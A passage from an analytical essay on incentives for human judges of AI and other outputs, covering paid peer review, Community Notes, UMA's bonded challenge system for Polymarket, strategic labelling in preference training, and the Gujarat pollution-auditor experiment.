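| Invitations that led to a review | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| Time to complete a review | 11 days | 12 days |

The money may have helped persuade people both to accept the invitation and to deliver the review. About 94 percent of those who accepted the paid invitation delivered a review, compared with 88 percent of those who accepted an unpaid one. Editors graded 62 percent of the reviews and found no difference in quality.

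The additional reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for free. It spent $51,500 on 206 reviews. At the unpaid rate, the same invitations would have produced about 175, so each additional review cost roughly $1,650. The difference in completed reviews was barely statistically significant, so the true cost could be much higher or lower.

The $250 payment made reviews only about a day faster, whereas the $100 payment at the *Journal of Public Economics* made them about eight days faster. The most likely reason is that the economists had to meet a deadline to be paid. But the medical referees were already much quicker, so they had less room to speed up.

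*Biology Open* reported a far bigger change. According to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, which relays a *Nature* article, reviewers paid $284 each took 4.6 business days and unpaid ones took 38 days, with no loss of quality. But the journal had recruited a pool of paid reviewers in advance and asked them to work quickly, so its editors no longer had to send invitations and hope somebody accepted. The comparison can't separate the effect of payment from that of having reviewers ready, which may well have mattered more.

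### Rejecting the papers of negligent reviewers

Large AI conferences can make a stronger threat, which is to reject a reviewer's own papers, because many of their reviewers have also submitted papers. In 2025, the organizers of the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that they would otherwise have accepted, because each had an author who had been a highly irresponsible reviewer. Some of these reviewers had abandoned their reviews and others had submitted extremely poor ones, including some written by language models.

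An accepted paper can be worth far more to a young researcher than any plausible reviewing fee, so the threat of losing one works like a very large deposit that requires no cash. The penalty covers bad reviews as well as missing ones, so a reviewer can't escape it by sending in a few careless lines. But the organizers have to be able to recognize carelessness, and the penalty also hurts co-authors who did nothing wrong. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adopted a milder measure the same year. Late reviewers couldn't see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished the ones they owed.

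These conferences didn't randomly assign the threats, so it is hard to tell how much the threats improved reviewing. Reviewers in a hurry can also ask a chatbot to write a review that looks careful. In 2026, ICML, another machine learning conference, rejected hundreds of papers by authors who had used language models in their reviews after agreeing not to.

A company that hires people to judge chatbot answers usually has nothing comparable to withhold except further work.

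### Paying people to stand by

Some judgments are needed almost immediately. If a coding agent needs permission to run a command, the programmer using it won't want to wait for somebody to notice the case in a queue. A bonus for speed can't help until a judge has seen the case, but the principal can pay people to be ready before a case arrives.

In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers half a cent a minute to be on call. The workers could do other things until an alert signaled that a task was ready. When they had been waiting for no more than ten minutes, about half or more responded within two seconds and most within three.

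The researchers used these workers to run a camera that recorded a short video, from which the workers chose the best frame. It produced a picture in roughly ten seconds. The software detected when several workers were looking at the same part of the video, then confined everyone to that part. This saved time but left workers less chance to find a better frame elsewhere. They were choosing among photographs, which most people can do at a glance, rather than judging an AI's work.

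Half a cent a minute is only 30 cents an hour. At a more realistic $15 an hour, each case costs 25 cents if the judge handles 60 an hour, and $15 if the judge handles only one. So standby pay is much cheaper per case for a platform with a steady flow of work, or for several companies that share a pool of judges.

It also saves little time when the judging itself is slow. If a chatbot answer takes six minutes to read properly, it hardly matters whether the judge arrives in two seconds or twenty. A company that wants the verdict within ten seconds has to accept a judgment made at a glance. Even small gains in care take time. Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus, for example, made people slightly more accurate but reduced the number of photographs they finished.

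### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large system in which unpaid volunteers judge text that an AI may have written. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. In July 2025, X began accepting notes written by developers' AI programs. Only people can rate notes, and the same rating rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote them.

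X's software estimates each contributor's viewpoint from her past ratings, and it shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A note that pleases one political side and annoys the other normally stays hidden, even if the first side has more raters.

Contributors earn standing instead of money. A new contributor must earn points by rating notes before she can write any. She gains points when her rating matches the status a note eventually receives, and loses points when it contradicts that status. A rating counts only if she makes it before the note gets a status, so she can't wait for the result and then agree with it.

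A contributor loses nothing by staying silent. In terms of the earlier inequality, *f* and *m* are zero, and *b* and *d* are points. If she gained as much from a match as she lost from a mismatch, she would improve her standing when undecided by guessing whenever she had more than an even chance of being right. But there are many other notes, so she can move on to one she understands.

As a result, many notes never get enough support. A 2025 report by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 percent of notes never reached the public. The average time from submission to publication had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, still much longer than most posts attract attention. A few very slow notes can raise the average, so the typical published note probably appeared sooner. These figures mostly cover notes by people, since X had not yet admitted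 AI writers when the institute collected its data.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI-written notes. Over three months, the researchers' AI program wrote about 1,600 notes on X, which they compared with about 1,300 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. Raters with different political views tended to rate the AI's notes more favourably than the human notes. The AI's notes also scored higher for helpfulness when the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post.

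This is encouraging about the quality of the notes, but it relies on raters who may not be judging carefully. A well-written note with a subtle error might please people on both sides, especially if they don't open its sources. We also can't tell from the study whether AI notes reach the public faster, because AI and human notes arrived at different times and different numbers of people saw them.

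An AI program can write a note within minutes of a post, but the note then has to wait for people to rate it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a paper by X staff and academics, warns that a flood of AI notes could overwhelm the volunteer raters. If the number of ratings stays the same, more notes means fewer ratings for each. Rewarding early agreement may do little for the notes that most need attention. Contributors earn nothing for rating a note that never gets a status, and they can gain points more reliably on notes whose outcome is easy to predict.

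## Accepting outputs unless someone pays to challenge them

A company posts an output along with a bond, which is a deposit it can lose. The output stands after a waiting period unless someone puts up a *challenge bond* to contest it. Human judges see only contested outputs, and the side they rule against loses its bond. Accepting outputs by default takes much less human effort than the approach of Community Notes, which hides a note until enough people approve it.

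### How UMA settles a question

UMA, whose token holders vote on disputed facts, has run a system of this kind for the prediction market Polymarket since 2022. According to UMA, whoever needs an answer posts a question with instructions for settling it, and sets the reward, the bond size and the waiting period. A proposer then posts an answer and a bond. If nobody disputes the answer during the waiting period, it stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus the reward.

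Polymarket says its bond is typically $750 and its waiting period is two hours. The reward is usually only $5, according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. A challenger must match the proposer's bond. After the first challenge, somebody proposes an answer again. If that one is challenged too, UMA's voters debate the question for a day or two and then take about two more days to vote. A disputed answer therefore takes four to six days to become final, compared with about two hours for an undisputed one.

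UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives an example in which each side posts a $10,000 bond. The winner gets back her bond plus $5,000 of the loser's, and UMA keeps the other $5,000. If the winner received the loser's whole bond, a dishonest proposer who expected a challenge could challenge herself first and lose nothing.

Few answers are challenged. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in blockchain records, a rate of about 1 percent. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1 percent of those settled through UMA. Even fewer go to a vote, and UMA says that 99.8 percent of requests settle without one. But disputes are becoming more common. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*,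 reported in May 2026 that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had been disputed so far that year, more than in all of 2025.

Even when disputes are rare, undisputed answers can still be wrong. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which discusses a baseball market that paid out wrongly, says the system works well "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals". Nobody can challenge an answer after the waiting period ends. It is also unclear how well challengers find subtle mistakes. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified time, which anyone can notice by checking a clock.

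Choosing proposers more carefully may prevent many of these errors. In September 2025 Polymarket began restricting who could propose answers in some markets. Under the rules UMA later adopted, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and at least 95 percent accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent between August and the first month of the restriction. The comparison has no control group, so a change in the mix of questions may explain some of the fall. A company could similarly let AI models post outputs without prior review only on tasks where they have a good record.

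### When challenging pays

Suppose that inspecting an output costs a potential challenger *k*, that a share *p* of outputs are faulty, and that she always recognizes a fault and earns *B* for a successful challenge. As for a Truebit verifier looking for forced errors, inspection pays only if

*p* · *B* > *k*.

If inspection costs $5, a challenger's reward must be more than $100 when 5 percent of outputs are faulty and more than $5,000 when 0.1 percent are. In the second case, receiving half of UMA's $10,000 bond would only let her break even. On Polymarket she gains at most half of a $750 bond, or $375, so inspection pays only if more than about 1.3 percent of answers are wrong. Polymarket has the advantage that many of its questions take seconds to check and traders have bet their own money on the answers.

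A challenger can also lose when she is right, because the judges may not agree with her. If she wins with probability *v* and otherwise loses her own bond *D*, she will challenge a fault she has found only if *vB* is more than (1 − *v*)*D*. Under UMA's rules she gains at most half of what she risks, so she has to be more than two-thirds sure of winning, however large the bond is. If she spots a fault with probability *q* and never mistakes a good output for a faulty one, inspection pays if

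*p* · *q* · [*vB* − (1 − *v*)*D*] > *k*.

For example, suppose a challenger spots 80 percent of faults, wins 90 percent of her challenges and gains half of the loser's bond when she wins. If 5 percent of outputs are faulty, the bond must be about $360, compared with $200 if she never missed a fault or lost a challenge. If 0.1 percent are faulty, it must be about $17,900 instead of $10,000. Competition raises the required bond further, because if two equally fast people inspect every output, each wins the reward only half the time.

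The bond therefore doesn't make inspection free. Anyone who inspects every output must earn at least $5 per output on average, which is what a company would pay a judge for the same work. The bond saves money on panels of judges, who no longer have to review outputs that nobody contests. Inspection itself becomes cheaper only if it is done by people who have their own reasons to inspect, or if it isn't done at all. The verifier's dilemma also returns if the threat of a challenge makes companies remove every fault beforehand.

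The terms must also be worthwhile for the company that posts the output. If challengers catch every fault and receive half the bond, the smallest bond that covers their inspection costs would lose the company an average of $10 per output at either error rate. No company would accept this for a chatbot answer worth a few cents. It might for a security audit or a large insurance claim, and the risk of losing the bond would give it a reason to hold back outputs it doubted.

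### When the losers blame the voters

Once somebody pays to challenge an answer, the result depends on the voters. In spring 2026, UMA's voters had to decide whether Israel and Hezbollah had reached a ceasefire. Israel had agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether that covered Hezbollah. Voters with 87 percent of the tokens said it did. Mint reports that traders who lost money set up a forum called "Whale Eaters", where they accused large token holders of manipulation. They focused on UMA.rocks, a service that pools people's tokens and lets a committee vote with them.

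James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, replied that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He said the complaints came from a few traders who had lost their bets and wanted someone to blame. UMA.rocks accounted for about 8 percent of votes in recent disputes, too few to have decided this one directly. But some traders treat it as a guide to how UMA will rule. If voters follow it too, the 87 percent majority may partly reflect copying, like the high rates of coherence at Kleros.

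The accusation is harder to dismiss in an earlier case. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, no qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes", someone else challenged it, and the vote upheld the "yes". Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* says a single holder with more than 25 percent of UMA's tokens forced the result. That is well short of the 65 percent UMA requires, so this holder would have needed support from other voters, who may have agreed or may have wanted to be on the winning side. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

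Some disputes are about what the question means. In a market with more than $60 million in trades, people bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026. It sold some between May 26 and 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) explains that voters had to decide whether the date of the sale or the date of its confirmation counted. Larger bonds don't make ambiguous rules clearer. A company that wants people to challenge AI outputs has to say in advance what counts as a fault, or challengers will be betting on how the judges read the rules.

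Liu, Yang and colleagues would let anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post another bond and take the case to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agreed, the voters responsible would lose their stakes, and that money would compensate the people affected. The system would accept a case for voting only if the voters had enough at stake to make a false verdict unprofitable, and it would pay them more for questions that were harder to check. In simulations using Polymarket and UMA records, the total reward needed was no more than about $120 for 99 percent of accepted cases under the main assumptions, and less than $500 when checking was expensive. The simulations don't test whether real voters would read the evidence for that money.

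### When an AI gives the first answer

UMA has experimented with an AI proposer, the Optimistic Truth Bot, since March 2025. According to UMA (2025), the bot first sorts questions by type. For prices and sports scores, it writes a short program to fetch the data. For other questions, it uses the AI search service Perplexity and keeps only statements with a source. Another component checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about what went wrong. After four failed attempts, the bot marks the question "Too Early" and tries again five minutes later.

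In July 2025 the bot was still only publishing recommendations on the social network X, and it ran only after a person had proposed an answer. UMA said it hoped to connect the bot directly to the system as its accuracy improved. The experiment therefore lets people compare the AI's answers with human ones, but doesn't show whether they would risk money to correct the AI.

Gensyn, a company that develops AI and blockchain technology, proposes making it hard for voters to overturn an AI's answer. Let ε be the AI's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. When the AI is right, somebody who wants a false verdict needs a share α of the votes. When the AI is wrong, she only has to stop the other voters from correcting it, which takes a share of about 1 − α. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as

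max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα},

which is lowest when α = 1 − ε. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, voters would need a 95 percent majority to overturn its answer, and the vulnerability would be 0.0475. Gensyn calculates that it can't go below 0.5 if an attacker can influence the first answer as well.

This requires an AI whose answer doesn't depend on who has bet on what, a property Gensyn calls *credible neutrality*. The Optimistic Truth Bot lacks this property because its checking component rejects an answer if Polymarket's prices imply at least 85 percent confidence in the opposite outcome. The check catches faulty data, but it also lets traders influence the answer.

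The 95 percent threshold also makes the AI's mistakes hard to overturn. Anyone with slightly more than 5 percent of the votes could keep a wrong answer in place, and so could a few honest voters who found it persuasive. Even the 87 percent majority in the ceasefire vote would have been too small to overturn an AI's answer. Gensyn acknowledges that language models make predictable kinds of mistakes, which an attacker could exploit. A company more worried about AI error than bribery would want a much lower threshold.

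Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes letting an AI decide the outcomes of prediction markets. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published on the website of the investment firm a16z crypto, he would fix the model and its instructions before trading opens. He argues that it matters more for the model to be predictable than perfect, because traders can allow for its quirks in the prices they pay. People who rely on a chatbot's medical advice can't protect themselves this way.

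### Why AI outputs lack challengers

Polymarket has traders on both sides of every question, and each side loses money if the other's answer wrongly stands. Many AI outputs have no such opponents. Suppose a bank's AI understates a woman's income when summarizing her loan application, and the bank refuses the loan. She learns of the refusal but not of the summary, so she doesn't know there is anything to challenge. Even if she knew, the bank might not recognize her right to contest it, and someone who needs a loan may not have $750 for a bond.

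Strangers can't easily challenge the summary for her either, because the bank has to keep her application confidential. The same is true of most conversations with chatbots. UMA lets anyone dispute an answer, which works only if everyone can see the question and the evidence. For private outputs, a company would have to give approved inspectors access or remove personal details first, and removing those details could also remove what an inspector needs to find the fault.

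### Ways to pay for challenges

A public fund could add to the challenger's reward when the bond is too small. But if the total reward exceeds the bond, a company can profit by challenging its own faulty outputs. Suppose a company posts a $200 bond, and a successful challenger receives $100 of it plus $150 from the fund. The company could submit a faulty output, challenge it under another name and make $50. The total reward must therefore stay below the bond, so even with public money, a company whose outputs are faulty 0.1 percent of the time would need a bond of more than $5,000.

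A bounty for verified faults needs no bond from either side, and works best when one discovery fixes many outputs. Polymarket offers up to $5 million for critical faults in its new software, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A single such report could protect every user. Finding one wrong chatbot answer to one customer is rarely worth thousands of dollars, but finding a whole class of errors, such as a model regularly confusing two units of dosage, might be. The company has to pay specialists to check the reports, and people can use chatbots to write hundreds of false ones because sending them is free. A small refundable fee would discourage that, but it would again exclude people without money.

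If the harmed person knows about the fault but can't afford to contest it, somebody else could pay. Kleros lets outsiders contribute to the cost of an appeal and share in the losing side's money if they back the winner. An outsider who would double her money if the appeal succeeded, and lose it otherwise, would support any appeal with a better than even chance. She still has to spend time studying the case, so small claims will attract few backers. Outside funding also doesn't help the loan applicant who never learns about the summary.

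Random checks don't depend on anybody noticing a fault. If a company produces 100,000 outputs a month, judges can inspect 200 at random for $1,000, instead of all of them for $500,000. If 5 percent are faulty, their estimate of the fault rate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. But if 0.1 percent are faulty, the judges will find no faults about four times out of five. Either way, nearly all of the faulty outputs remain in use, because the judges inspect only one output in 500. Random checks can also motivate the AI's developer if it pays a penalty for each fault found, but the penalty would have to be 500 times as large to have the same effect as inspecting everything.

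Vitalik Buterin has promoted a version of this under the name "distilled human judgment". Its best-known use is Deep Funding, a series of contests about how to divide money among the open-source projects that Ethereum's software relies on. Contestants, who can use AI models, submit weights for how much each project contributed to the software built on it. Human jurors compare only a small sample of the projects in pairs, judging which contributed more and by how much. The submissions that best fit the jurors' answers score highest. Contestants don't know which projects the jurors will compare, so they have to choose reasonable weights for all of them.

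An organizer that needs 300 comparisons from jurors instead of 30,000 can afford to pay $50 for each and give jurors time to think. But contestants do best by predicting what jurors will say, so if jurors overrate famous projects, a successful model will too. The organizer also needs a way to make jurors careful, and it can't test them with known-answer questions because nobody knows a project's true contribution.

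### How long to wait

A longer waiting period gives challengers more time but delays every output, including the good ones. Suppose inspectors come across a particular output at random, and any of them would recognize a fault. The chance that nobody looks before the period ends depends on how often they come:

| Average time between inspectors | 2-hour wait | 1-day wait | 3-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
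| 1 hour | 14% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 day | 92% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 week | 99% | 87% | 65% |

UMA's default waiting period of two hours may be enough for a popular bet that thousands of traders are watching. For an obscure AI output that someone looks at once a week, even three days is usually too short, and paying for an inspection would help more than waiting longer. UMA recommends longer periods for questions that need more thought and involve large but infrequent payments, such as insurance claims. OpenZeppelin, which audited UMA's software for Polymarket's new contracts, describes a bond and waiting period that can differ for each request within a fixed range.

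Waiting also ties up money. If a company posts 10,000 outputs a day with a $200 bond on each, a two-hour wait would lock up about $167,000 at any time, and a three-day wait would lock up $6 million. With $10,000 bonds, a three-day wait would lock up $300 million.

Some users can't wait at all. UMA suggests that a "designated waiter" could act on the answer at once and bear the risk until the waiting period ends. Across, a service for moving money between blockchains, works this way. An intermediary charges a fee to pay the user almost immediately, then waits several hours to be reimbursed. If an AI approved $1,000 refunds and 0.1 percent of them were wrong, an intermediary that bore the whole loss would have to charge at least $1 per refund, plus the cost of tying up its money.

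This works because one dollar can replace another. If a programming agent deletes the only copy of a file or publishes a password, a successful challenge two hours later may pay for some of the damage but can't reverse it. Such actions need approval beforehand, or software that delays them and keeps a backup. Labels for training a model are much easier to handle, because a developer can leave them open to challenge for weeks before using them. After training, the developer can delete a bad label from the data, but removing its influence on the model may require retraining it.

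## Judges and paymasters who want a particular verdict

The payment rules described so far assume that a judge cares about her pay and effort, and has no stake in the verdict unless somebody bribes her. But a person who labels chatbot answers may want the model to share her politics or recommend her employer's products. A payment for honest labels will stop her from lying only if the money matters more to her than the influence. A developer can also try to combine the labels in a way that leaves her nothing to gain by lying.

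### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose three judges say how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 (answer everything) to 10 (always send people to a doctor). Their honest views are 3, 4 and 8, and each wants the chatbot to end up as close as possible to her own number. The developer trains the chatbot to match the average, which is 5.

The third judge can raise the average to 5.67 by reporting 10. If the others expect this, the first will report 0 and the second will report 2 to bring the average to the 4 she wants. None of the three can then do better by changing her report, but the developer has collected 0, 2 and 10, none of which is a judge's real view. If only some judges exaggerate, the honest ones lose influence.

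Now suppose the developer uses the median, or middle report, which is 4. If the third judge reports 10, the median is still 4. She can move it only by reporting less than 4, which takes it further from what she wants. The first judge wants a lower median but can only raise it, and the second already has the median she wants. Each judge therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. This protection fails if one person controls two of the three accounts, because she can then set the median herself.

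The median also stays the same however far the third judge is from the other two. The distances from the honest views add up to 5 with the median and 6 with the average, but the squared distances add up to 17 with the median and 14 with the average. So the median is worse only if the developer thinks one large disappointment matters more than several small ones.

A judge who compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them can still exaggerate a preference by choosing one kind of answer too often. Reward models estimate how strongly people prefer something from how often they choose it, so a judge who honestly prefers the more cautious answer in 70 percent of pairs can make her preference look stronger by choosing it in all of them.

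A judge can also mislabel pairs that don't include her favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard training on preference labels works like a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its average rank. Voters in a Borda count can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Similarly, a judge who likes style A best, B almost as much and C not at all can choose C whenever she sees it beside B. This lowers B's score and makes A more likely to win.

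### How much damage one judge can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses judges who care only about how the trained model behaves. It assumes that a judge's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that she can label answers as if her weights were different. The developer wants to maximise the judges' average satisfaction.

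One of their examples has two judges and two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first judge values only brevity and the second only warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both judges are honest, the developer chooses A, because it gives them a total satisfaction of 1 and B gives them 0.75. But if the first judge pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their ratings of warmth cancel out and only brevity counts, so the developer chooses B. The first judge's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

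In the worst case, a single strategic judge can destroy nearly all of the benefit to everyone by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, including her, but that happens to accompany something she slightly likes. This requires the other judges to have weak preferences. If there are 100 judges, each of the other 99 cares only 1/99 as much as the strategic judge pretends to, so her false preference can outweigh all of theirs combined. The developer could limit the damage by scaling every judge's weights to the same size, but that would also erase real differences in how much people care.

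The worst case applies to an academic method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up the judges' estimated preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a second method, which tries to please the least satisfied judge, also rewards lying. They didn't test whether real labellers exploit either method.

### What honesty costs

A method is *strategyproof* if honest labelling is each judge's best choice whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* judges, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/*k* of the possible satisfaction, however many labels it collects.

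The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. By this theorem, a voting rule that uses no randomness, can produce at least three outcomes and never rewards lying must always choose one particular voter's favourite. Suppose each of ten judges has a different favourite style, worth 1 to that judge and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the second choice gives a total satisfaction of 9.9, but always choosing one judge's favourite gives only about 1.

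The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. It could then make answers briefer without making them colder, unlike in the example with only two styles. Under this assumption, they propose a method called the *pessimistic median*:

1. The developer estimates each judge's weights from her labels, along with a margin of error.
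2. For each feature, it takes the median of the judges' weights. Because the individual weights are uncertain, this gives a range of plausible medians.
3. It scores each possible version of the model by the lowest satisfaction that any of these plausible medians implies, and chooses the version with the highest score.

If the developer could estimate the weights perfectly, honesty would be each judge's best choice. The first judge in the earlier example couldn't gain by pretending to dislike warmth, because the developer would set brevity separately. With a limited number of labels, errors in the estimates can create small rewards for lying. The most a judge can gain is proportional to

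κ√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of labels from each judge, and κ is larger if her labels tell the developer little about some of the models it might choose. Four times as many labels would halve this limit if κ stayed the same.

The limit on how much quality the developer loses has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

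where the second part also depends on how well the labels cover the best model. The first part is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of judges grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of judges. If a developer doubles the number of judges, it needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

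The first part shrinks only if the median view approaches the average view as more judges join. The proof assumes this is generally true, but the assumption fails when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 70 percent of people mildly dislike safety warnings (a weight of −1) and 30 percent depend on them (a weight of 5). The average is 0.8, so the developer should include the warnings, but the median is −1 however many judges the developer hires.

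The pessimistic median also gives judges no reason to read carefully, since the model leaves out the effort this takes. A judge who answers at random would appear to have weights near zero, and if enough judges did this, the medians would be mostly noise.

Several researchers have proposed payment schemes to discourage lying in a different way. The classic version charges each judge for the loss her labels impose on the others. In the brevity example, the first judge gains 0.25 by lying and lowers the second judge's satisfaction by 0.5, so a charge of 0.5 would make the lie unprofitable. But the developer would have to know what each judge's satisfaction is worth in money, and people who label answers for a living are unlikely to agree to pay for the effect their labels have on others.

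### Weighting judges by their record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose giving more influence to judges who have been accurate in the past. In each round, judges report how likely it is that the first of two answers is better, and the developer takes a weighted average of their reports. Once it learns which answers its customers preferred, it updates each judge's weight:

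new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The number α controls how quickly inaccurate judges lose influence. For five judges and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A judge who always says 50 percent has an average squared error of 0.25. After 100 rounds, a judge with an average of 0.15 will have about 3.4 times as much weight as that judge.

This rule discourages exaggeration for the same reason that squared errors encourage honest forecasts in peer scoring. If a judge is 70 percent sure that customers will prefer the first answer, her expected squared error is 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Hao and Duan prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the combined reports become about as accurate as the best single judge, whereas simple averages and medians may never reach that accuracy. Their simulations support the result, but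 used randomly generated judges' opinions and customers' preferences.

Applying the rule requires knowing which answer customers preferred in every pair. A developer that has this information could train the model on it directly, so the judges are useful mainly because their labels arrive sooner. The rule also penalizes a judge who objects to a popular mistake, as a payment for matching the majority does.

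A more basic problem is that Hao and Duan assume judges want as much weight as possible for its own sake. Someone who wants to change the model could judge honestly to build up weight, then lie on the few questions she cares about. In a round of 50 pairs, lying about one pair raises her average squared error by at most 0.02, which reduces her weight by about a quarter of 1 percent, and in the last round there is no penalty for lying.

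The same assumption leads Hao and Duan to say that a median encourages lying. In their version, each judge wants the developer to select her report as the median, so she reports whatever she expects the others to report, and they may all converge on a number that none of them believes. The median encouraged honesty among the three judges with views on medical questions because they wanted the result to be close to their own views and didn't care whose report produced it.

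### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A judge with no views of her own may still want to please whoever pays her. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there had been required to get a yearly report from an outside auditor that they chose and paid themselves. The auditor had to visit three times a year to measure pollution.

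Under the rules, an audit firm couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for reporting falsely. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the others:

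- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these re-checks but not which readings they would cover.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

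Near the end, the colleges also checked plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot and dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

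The new system eliminated about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because several plants under the old system had extremely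 high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

### What the fee contributed

The researchers had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so the experiment can't show how much the higher fee achieved. A flat fee probably wouldn't have done much by itself, because auditors receive it whether or not they take the measurements. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than plants had been paying, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. An average auditor would have made more money by continuing to invent readings.

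The higher fee let auditors do honest work without losing money. It may also have given them more to lose if the re-checks exposed them, as high pay does for a judge who fears removal from a labelling platform. The researchers cite a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when audits were reasonably likely. That fits the view that a higher fee encourages honesty because people fear losing it. Extra income alone can't explain the Gujarat results, since firms that worked under both systems had the extra money but reported differently at the two groups of plants.

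The evidence about accuracy pay is more direct, because that pay began a year after the other changes. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for earlier trends. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because something else may have changed at the start of that year. Accuracy pay also can't account for the whole improvement, because auditors under the new system had reported more pollution from the start, when their pay was still flat.

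The re-checks may have improved accuracy on their own. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at those plants became more accurate there. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

They also argue that each change depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the re-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but let plants bargain over the price, the fee might not have covered the cost of the measurements. Without re-checks, a plant could have secretly paid its assigned auditor for a good report.

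### Which parts would work for AI

Random assignment and a central fund don't require anyone to know the right answer. A regulator could collect money from AI developers, hire qualified assessors and assign them to models at random, so that no developer could reward a lenient assessor with more work. This would be harder if few organizations had the necessary expertise, because the same assessor would often return to the same developer and might hope to work for it later.

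Re-checks and accuracy pay work only if somebody else can repeat the measurement. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology as the auditors. An assessor can repeat a test of how often a model gives instructions for making a weapon, provided the developer keeps the same version available and the assessors agree on what counts as instructions. But if two assessors disagree about whether a developer's safety precautions are adequate, that doesn't show that either was careless or biased. Paying them to agree would bring back the problems of peer scoring.

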